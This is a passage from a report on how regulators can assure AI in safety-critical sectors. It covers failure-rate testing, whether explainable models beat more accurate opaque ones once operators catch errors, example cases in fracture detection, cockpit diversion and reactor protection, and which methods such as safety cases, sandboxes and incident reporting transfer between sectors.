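London's argument depends on being able to measure how often a system fails, which is difficult when failures have to be extremely rare. Suppose a system fails with probability p each time it is needed, independently of other times. The chance that it passes n tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

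(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

To support a claim of at most one failure in 10,000 demands, a developer therefore needs about 30,000 tests without a failure. For aviation's target of one failure in a billion hours, the same formula gives the three billion hours calculated earlier. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 1,000 years to accumulate that many.

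Thirty thousand tests are feasible in a simulator, taking 500 hours at one minute each. But a system that only just meets the target has a 5% chance of passing all of them, and even one with a tenth of that failure rate has only a 74% chance. A single failure raises the number of tests needed to about 47,000. If the developer retrains a neural network to fix the failure, the count starts again.

The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real demands. Adelard considers it more practical to treat an AI component's failures as random, because it is hard to work out which inputs cause them. This is reasonable if the developer samples tests from the conditions the system will face. But if the simulator never combines a stuck valve with a broken sensor, the tests can't show how the system handles that combination, however many the developer runs.

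Engineers can read a simple model to work out how it will behave in cases that no test covers. If a rule shuts down a reactor whenever pressure exceeds 160 bar, no other measurement can change its output. Engineers still have to show that 160 bar is the right threshold and that the sensor, code and switches work. But they can do this with physics and established methods, and don't have to search for strange combinations of inputs that might make the rule fail.

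Post-hoc explanations can't provide the same assurance. Rudin notes that an explanation that agrees with a black box 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time. To support a failure rate of one in 10,000, a simple approximation would have to differ from the black box less than once in 10,000 cases, and showing this would take about 30,000 comparisons without a difference. These comparisons take less work than ordinary tests because nobody needs to know the right answer, but they still miss inputs nobody thinks to try.

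### When operators catch more errors

If a person checks each output, the number of errors that get through depends on both the model and the person. Let e be the share of outputs that are wrong and d the share of those errors that the operator catches and corrects in time. With s for the simpler model and o for the opaque one, the simpler model is safer only if

e_s(1 − d_s) < e_o(1 − d_o)

Suppose the opaque model is wrong 1% of the time and operators catch 20% of its errors. In 100,000 outputs, it makes 1,000 errors and 800 get through. If the simpler model is wrong 3% of the time, it makes 3,000 errors, and operators must catch more than 2,200 of them, or over 73%, for fewer errors to get through than with the opaque model. The table shows how this requirement changes with the simpler model's error rate.

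| Simpler model's error rate | Share of its errors that operators must catch |
|---|---|
| 1.1% | More than 27% |
| 1.5% | More than 47% |
| 2% | More than 60% |
| 3% | More than 73% |
| 5% | More than 84% |

Explainability can easily make up for a small loss of accuracy, but it can make up for a large loss only if it helps operators catch many more errors. If an explainable model is wrong three times as often as an opaque one, operators have to catch more than two-thirds of its errors to let fewer through than if they used the opaque model with no checking at all. In the GPT-4 trial, radiologists rejected about 70% of the wrong diagnoses whether or not they saw the model's step-by-step reasoning. If operators caught 70% of the opaque model's errors, they would have to catch more than 90% of the explainable model's errors to let fewer through.

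The condition leaves out several things that could reverse the result:

- **Unequal harms.** Suppose missing a tumour is 100 times as harmful as a false alarm. An opaque model that lets through 400 misses and 400 false alarms does 40,400 units of harm. A simpler model that lets through 100 misses and 900 false alarms does only 10,900, despite letting through more errors. Operators can also cause harm by rejecting correct outputs. If they reject 1% of the opaque model's 99,000 correct outputs, that adds 990 mistakes, more than the 800 errors that got through.
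- **Correlated errors.** Doctors may miss the same faint fractures as the software, so their average success at catching errors may say little about the hardest cases. The simpler model's extra errors may be on easy cases, which doctors would catch without an explanation. An error can also affect many users at once, for example if 1,000 aircraft with the same software meet the same unusual weather.
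- **Backup systems.** If a backup fails to stop a share b of the errors that operators miss, the remaining risk is e(1 − d)b. If b is the same for both models, the comparison doesn't change, but the difference may become too small to matter. If the backup shares a sensor with one of the models, b will probably be higher for that model.

### A diagnostic device

A regulator can measure the fracture software's failure rate well enough by testing it, without inspecting the model. The software misses about 9% of fractures, and a test on 1,000 fractures can estimate that figure to within about two percentage points. The regulator also needs separate figures for groups such as older patients.

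Operators are unlikely to make up for the accuracy that a readable model would lose. Suppose a black box misses 9% of fractures, and a readable model misses 30% because it can't make good use of pixels. If radiologists find half of the fractures that the black box misses, the two together miss 4.5%. To do better with the readable model, radiologists would have to find more than 85% of the fractures it misses. Trials of explanations have shown nothing close to a rise from 50% to 85%, though they mostly tested explanations added to black boxes. The regulator should therefore approve the black box if it performs well in trials with radiologists, and treat a heatmap as an optional feature that needs its own evidence.

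The answer could be different for software that predicts complications from patients' records. Suppose the black box is wrong 10% of the time, the readable model is wrong 10.5% of the time, and doctors catch 40% of the black box's errors. They would have to catch only about 43% of the readable model's errors for the same number to go uncaught. Cinà and colleagues point out that inputs such as blood glucose, unlike pixels, have a clear meaning for doctors, so it is plausible that doctors would catch slightly more errors. A trial could show whether they do.

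### A cockpit advisory

Suppose an AI system suggests where to divert when a flight can't reach its destination. The crew makes the decision, so the benefit of a simpler model depends on how much time they have to check its suggestion. Suppose also that an opaque model is wrong 1% of the time and crews catch 20% of its errors, whether in cruise or on approach. The simpler model is wrong 2% of the time, and crews catch 70% of its errors in cruise but only 25% on approach.

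| Phase of flight | Opaque model's errors that get through | Simpler model's errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| Approach | 0.8% | 1.5% |

The simpler model is safer in cruise but nearly twice as dangerous during an approach. A regulator could approve it for cruise only, or require evidence for each phase of flight. Developers could measure the share of errors that crews catch by planting errors in a flight simulator.

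Testing would give only part of the remaining evidence. If the regulator wanted at most one dangerous suggestion in 100,000, the developer would need to simulate about 300,000 diversions with no dangerous suggestions. These could cover ordinary weather and airport closures, but probably not every combination of an engine failure, a damaged runway and a medical emergency. Conventional software could reject any suggestion that breaks a fixed limit on fuel or runway length, whichever model produced it. If that check removes the most dangerous errors, the regulator has less reason to accept a simpler model's lower accuracy.

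### A reactor protection function

A reactor's protection system has to shut the reactor down when conditions become dangerous, often too quickly for a person to check the decision. If operators catch no errors, d is zero for both models, and the condition reduces to e_s < e_o. An explanation on the control-room screen would not affect safety at that moment.

The case for a readable model depends on what engineers can verify beforehand. If a plant needs its protection system once a year, collecting 30,000 real demands would take 30,000 years of operation. Developers would have to rely on simulations, which could leave out the unusual conditions that cause a real accident.

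Suppose a neural network and a simple pressure rule each respond correctly to 10,000 simulated emergencies. In 10,000 normal situations, the network causes 10 unnecessary shutdowns and the rule causes 50. The network is 99.95% accurate and the rule 99.75%. But even with no missed emergencies, the tests support only the claim that each system misses at most about 3 in 10,000. If the target is at most 1 in 10,000, engineers can supply the missing evidence for the rule by reading it and analysing the physics and equipment, while the network still lacks enough evidence to meet the target.

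The regulator should prefer the rule, even though it is less accurate on the test. Its unnecessary shutdowns mainly reduce the plant's electricity output, although they also put demands on other safety equipment. The readable rule would be the wrong choice if it missed more emergencies. Adelard notes that developers can often tune a system towards the safer kind of error, for example by making face recognition at a secure entrance err towards refusing access.

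Blackman and Veerapen (2025) make a similar distinction in a review of the arguments about medical AI. They find the case against black boxes that act autonomously compelling, but not the case against all medical AI that lacks explainability. A reactor could still use the neural network as an additional trigger. If either the rule or the network can start a shutdown and the network can't block the rule, the plant keeps its existing protection even if the network fails to act.

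## Which regulatory methods transfer between sectors?

Regulators can usually adopt another sector's way of organising evidence, such as a safety case or a scale of autonomy, but not its thresholds, because the evidence a system needs depends on how often it fails and how much harm a failure does. Even a well-established method may work less well in a new sector. Hospitals copied incident reporting from aviation and nuclear power, but researchers have found little evidence that it made patients safer.

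### Conditions for transfer

Whether a regulatory method will work in a new sector depends largely on how often failures occur, whether trials are possible, how long an operator has to act, how many identical units are in use, and whether the regulator prescribes means or sets goals.

The failure rate and the number of units determine how much a regulator can learn from systems already in service:

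reports per year = units × uses per unit per year × failure rate × share of failures reported

A device regulator can use error reports to correct some mistakes after release, but a nuclear regulator needs nearly all of its evidence beforehand. Suppose 500 hospitals each run the fracture software on 10,000 X-rays a year, one result in 1,000 is wrong in some new way, and staff report 2% of those errors. The regulator receives 100 reports a year. Now suppose ten reactors each need their protection software once a year, and it fails once in 10,000 demands. Even if operators report every failure, the regulator can expect one report in 1,000 years.

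Trials are also easier in medicine. Hospitals can run randomised trials of explanations, whereas a nuclear plant can test them only in a simulator, where operators know the emergency isn't real. The time available to act mainly affects explanations, because an operator has no time to use one during an automatic reactor shutdown.

A prescriptive regulator tells companies what to do, while a goal-setting regulator tells them what to achieve and judges their argument that they have achieved it. UK nuclear law mostly sets goals. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) concludes that goal-setting suits AI better than detailed rules, which take time to mature, though ONR was assessing its own approach. Flexibility can also leave companies uncertain about what the regulator will accept. The funding proposal for the same project, ONR's *Accelerating deployment of artificial intelligence in nuclear installations*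 (2025), reports that uncertainty about regulation discourages nuclear companies from adopting new technology.

### The methods compared

The table applies these conditions to the main methods from earlier sections. Regulators in some of the destinations already use the method.

| Method | Origin | Destination | What carries over | What breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading duties by autonomy and consequence | Aviation, nuclear | Medicine, banking | More checks where the AI acts alone or a failure is serious | A small harm per use can add up over millions of uses |
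| Separate explanations for separate audiences | Aviation | Medicine, nuclear | Brief reasons for operators, detailed evidence for certifiers and investigators | Patients need an explanation too, and some emergencies leave no time for one |
| Safety cases | Nuclear | Railways, vehicles, health software | A structured argument backed by evidence | Hospitals may lack a clear description of the service |
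| Pre-agreed change plans | Medical devices | Inspection and maintenance tools | Limits and tests agreed before retraining | Where failures must be very rare, every new version needs thousands of tests |
| Labels and model cards | Medical devices | Purchasing in nuclear and aviation | A standard summary of data, performance and limits | The supplier's figures may not hold at another site |
| Event recorders | Aviation | Medicine, nuclear, vehicles | A record of inputs, outputs and human actions | The record may not show why a neural network chose an output |
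| No-blame incident reporting | Aviation | Medicine | Staff can admit mistakes more freely | People often don't notice AI errors, and injured patients want the full truth |
| Specific reasons for decisions | Consumer credit | Triage, scarce treatments | The affected person can spot wrong data | Pixels give a person nothing to check |

Safety cases have spread furthest between sectors. In the UK they began in nuclear power, moved to petrochemicals, the military and railways, and then reached health software through two NHS standards, according to *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response*. They suit AI because they don't depend on settled technical standards, but the regulator needs staff who can judge the argument in a safety case.

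The move into healthcare exposed a gap, because hospitals often have no clear description of the service they provide. *A framework for synthesis of safety justification for digitally enabled healthcare services* therefore adds a step to define the service, which other standards already cover in aerospace. The gap could be serious for the fracture software, since a safety argument that assumes a radiologist checks every result fails if a junior doctor acts on the software alone at night. Nuclear engineers already know how to write a safety case, but *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) expects that it will be hard for traditional safety cases to give the certainty about AI that nuclear uses require.

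The broad idea of grading systems by autonomy and consequence transfers easily, and EASA, the nuclear regulators and US bank supervisors already use similar grades. But a grade based on one failure can mislead when many identical units are in use. For example, a booking system that wrongly delays one patient in 10,000 would delay 5,000 people over 50 million bookings. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes FDA as considering the number of patients exposed, along with the chance of a malfunction and the chance that it harms a patient.

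Pre-agreed change plans work when a developer can retest each version with few tests. To show with 95% confidence that an AI finds at least 90% of weld defects, the developer could require it to find all 29 defects in a test set, because a system that found only 90% would pass this test less than 5% of the time (0.9²⁹ ≈ 4.7%). The developer could repeat the test after every retraining, preferably with new defects, since engineers who keep adjusting a model to find the same 29 may make it worse at finding others. A protection function that may fail only once in 10,000 demands would need about 30,000 failure-free tests of each version for the same confidence.

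Labels are most useful when many buyers use the same product in similar conditions. A nuclear operator that buys a single system would still benefit from a model card, because it remains legally responsible for safety and must understand how the system can fail. However, ONR warns that asking suppliers for this kind of evidence may lead to disputes over intellectual property.

Specific reasons help when someone wants to contest a decision. A patient who is told why software ranked them as low priority could notice that it used the wrong age or missed a diagnosis, much as a loan applicant can notice that a debt listed against them is somebody else's. A control room operator is instead trying to work out what is wrong with the plant.

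### Recording and reporting failures

Investigators in other sectors need much the same records as those in the air traffic example. In the World Economic Forum's *AI in aviation* (2026), Eding Yi proposes similar records for AI flight systems, including records of why a system chose one option over the others. Yi would also treat each handover between a person, an onboard system and a digital service as an event to control. No international rulebook requires what Yi proposes.

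Recording why a neural network produced an output is the hard part, because the network's explanation may not reflect how it did so. A recorder can partly avoid this problem by storing the exact inputs and the model version. If the model is frozen and its calculations are repeatable, investigators can rerun it, changing one input at a time, to see what would have altered the output. Hospitals already keep X-rays, so for the fracture software they would mainly need to store the version, the output and the doctor's response. A chatbot that generates text partly at random is harder to replay unless the recorder also stores the random choices.

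The history of incident reporting outside aviation isn't encouraging. US hospitals adopted it widely after an influential 1999 report on medical errors. *Barriers to Incident Reporting by Physicians* describes a significant lack of data showing that reporting led to improvement, and identifies doctors' low engagement as a critical problem.

No-blame investigation is also harder to justify in a hospital. It encourages staff to speak openly by restricting who can learn what they said, and the injured patient may be among those not told. *Duties of Candour in Healthcare* accepts that safer care for everyone could justify this, but finds no evidence that the restriction makes care safer. Investigators may also keep looking for individual mistakes. In the investigations examined by *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?*, a third of the recommendations were to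 review existing policies or educate staff.

Reports about AI devices have further weaknesses. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, studied 823 FDA-cleared devices and 943 linked adverse event reports from between 2010 and 2023. Fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of the events. No report gave the location of the event, and 73% did not indicate whether a health professional had made the report. Two reports were categorized as "death", but neither gave grounds for blaming the device. Babic and colleagues point out that nobody can judge a device's safety from the number of reports without knowing how often the device is used. A manufacturer with many reports may also be more diligent about filing them.

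FDA's categories are death, injury and malfunction, but an AI system can cause harm while working as designed. If the fracture software's miss rate among older patients rises from 30% to 40%, each missed fracture looks like one of the expected misses. Only a comparison with later diagnoses would reveal the change.

Reports should also cover what the user did. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 AI devices, of which 43 were recalled. Problems with how people used the device were the most common type, reported for 12 of the 43. The recall rate was 2.6% for devices with a clinical performance study and 7.8% for those without one. The numbers are small, and other differences between the devices could explain part of the gap.

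Hospitals have also borrowed broader safety methods, with mixed results. Airlines and other high-risk companies use safety management systems to assign responsibility for safety, find hazards and monitor performance. Of the five countries' health services examined in *Implementation of safety management systems (SMS) in healthcare* (de Bell, Zhelev and colleagues, 2026), only the Netherlands' had explicitly adopted this approach. The Dutch programme, begun in 2008, aimed to halve adverse events and potentially preventable deaths in five years. Some aspects of safety improved, but hospitals varied widely in how they carried out the programme and in what they achieved.

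*Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward* (Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods, 2017) examines a ranking of safety measures that favours removing a hazard over relying on people's behaviour. Clinical teams in four NHS hospitals planned 42 measures, and 35 of them were of a type the ranking treats as weak, such as training and better communication. Liberati and colleagues note that such measures can be highly effective in hospitals, and doubt that the ranking suits healthcare. The ranking would also place an explanation on a screen below an automatic limit on a valve. That order makes sense in a power plant, but engineers can't write an automatic limit for most diagnoses.

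### The UK's nuclear sandboxes

The best-documented transfer to nuclear regulation is the regulatory sandbox. ONR and the Environment Agency, England's environmental regulator, piloted one in 2023. According to their *Regulators’ Pioneer Fund (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology)*, it was the world's first in the nuclear industry.

The two nuclear regulators compared their plan with that of the UK's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), which had been running sandboxes for three years. The methods were similar. The CAA advised them to expect many applications to fail, but its sandboxes still revealed problems and benefits quickly. The nuclear regulators had to adapt the process to an industry with few licensed companies, relatively high compliance and flexible rules. They concluded that no single approach was likely to suit all regulators.

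The pilot consisted of workshops on mock safety cases, not trials in a working plant. The workshops considered two uses of AI, helping to judge whether a plant's structures are sound and supervising or controlling robot arms in a glove box. These uses raised such different questions that ONR and the Environment Agency favoured general principles over detailed rules.

Participants concluded that nobody could yet quantify an AI component's reliability, and the three-regulator paper later reached the same conclusion. Where a failure could be serious, they recommended assuming that the component will fail, with a probability of 1, and showing that the rest of the system can handle the failure. This test is useful for hospitals too. If a radiologist reads every X-ray independently, patients still have that reading when the fracture-detection software fails. The test would rule out using the software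 to decide which X-rays nobody reads, even if it were more accurate than the radiologists. Device regulators have less reason to be this cautious, because they can measure the failure rate in trials.

A further lesson from the pilot is that engineers who rely on a supplier's model card should assume that an AI system's training data are inadequate for a new operation unless they can show otherwise. They may also have to run some tests on site that would normally take place in a factory, because lighting or temperature could affect performance.

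A second project finished in March 2026 after seven months. ONR led it, with the Environment Agency, the Health and Safety Executive (which regulates workplace safety) and the Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator. The industrial partners were Rolls-Royce Submarines, Sellafield, Nuclear Restoration Services and NNB Generation Company, which is responsible for Hinkley Point C. ONR said the project involved more than 20 people from ten organisations and drew on medical, automotive and workplace safety experience.

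AMLAS, a University of York method for building a safety argument about machine learning, was one method that clearly came from another sector. ONR attributes it to the car industry in one part of its report and to medicine in another, so it is hard to tell which sector's experience shaped the findings.

Both of the project's uses involved computer vision. In the first, AI would inspect X-ray images of welds. One component would separate clear images from those with defects, and another would decide which defects need action. A radiographer would review the images with actionable defects but only sample the rest. The target, which is the current industry standard, is a 90% chance of detecting an actionable defect, shown with 95% confidence. A system that detected 90% would miss 100 of 1,000 such defects, and a radiographer who sampled 5% of the cleared images would see about five of the missed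 defects. The developers had trained and tested the models without any normal images, so their tests can't show how often the system would flag a sound weld.

The second use was characterising nuclear waste, in two applications. In one, AI would estimate how runny sludge is from the way drops of it deform, and advise an operator how much to put in a container. In the other, AI would identify certain items visually, and a conventional detector would check their gamma radiation. The existing manual process sends no items to the wrong category, while the AI detects only about 80% of the items it looks for. As ONR describes it, the gamma check covers items the AI has identified, so another check would have to catch the ones the AI misses.

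Explainability is a small part of the project's technical findings. ONR mentions clear explanations, transparent behaviour and visible uncertainty as ways to help people trust an AI system neither too much nor too little. It also says operators should understand broadly how the system works, what it is for and how it can fail. It does not ask for a reason for every output or for tests of whether explanations are faithful.

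ONR expects that, for now, each application will need its own framework of assurance evidence, in proportion to its role and risk. A system that does one job is easier to validate than a general-purpose one. For example, a person can check a weld-inspection system's answer by looking at the same weld. Good manufacturing leaves few real defects to train on, so developers may need synthetic images or data from other uses. The operator also needs a way to decide which later changes require complete revalidation, since not all of them do. This is close to the idea behind a pre-agreed change plan. ONR also suggests starting with strict controls and relaxing them if operating experience shows that they are unnecessary.

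ONR found no fundamental reason why either use would be incompatible with existing regulation. This conclusion is based on workshops and limited information, and it isn't a formal regulatory position. Whether the systems are safe enough will depend on their detailed design. The short timetable limited the topics the workshops covered and the number of suppliers and experts who could join, and partners had little time to comment on the report. ONR plans to review progress in early 2027.

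ONR had proposed to explore a framework for judging whether an AI use is ready for regulation, which other sectors might also be able to use. Its example criteria were an understanding of how the system fails, independent safeguards, experience from other industries or trials, and clear roles for people and AI, but they did not include explainability. ONR's final report on the project leaves work on wider frameworks for later.

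Sandboxes are also expensive to run. Both projects depended on competitive government grants, and ONR is considering industry funding or a lighter process with fewer participants.

### Costs and the case for a common standard

General-purpose AI tools can work poorly in regulated industries, as Shah and colleagues found in interviews with ten engineers. Three had stopped using AI to draw design diagrams. Another, who worked in telecoms, had planned two weeks for a design phase that took nearly six because of manual checking. The tools gave engineers no usable way to trace a diagram back to its requirements. They also confused technical terms such as "load balancer", which redistributes electrical power in a power grid but distributes network traffic in general software.

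The engineers most wanted a link from each part of a diagram to the requirement behind it. Such links would be useful in any sector that demands traceability, but the compliance checks would still differ because cars, medical devices and aircraft software each have their own standards.

A single standard for all sectors could reduce some of this work. *The Challenges of Balancing AI Compliance and Technological Innovations in Critical Sectors* (2026), a literature review, identifies fragmented regulation and barriers to innovation at small companies as major problems. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that researchers are fairly optimistic about adapting proven safety frameworks from nuclear power, aviation, medicines and finance.

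However, a common threshold would be too strict for some uses or too lax for others. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* finds no single method of setting acceptable risk that works for every case. Aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours would keep the fracture software out of hospitals even if it helped radiologists find more fractures, while the software's 9% miss rate would be far too high for a reactor protection system. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes aviation's reporting system as a useful model for AI, but notes that people disagree more about how to measure an AI system than about airworthiness standards, and that AI changes quickly.

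A narrower standard could specify how companies record the model version, the source of its data and the time of each output, because investigators in every sector need this information. The duty to explain would still need to vary with how much time people have to act.
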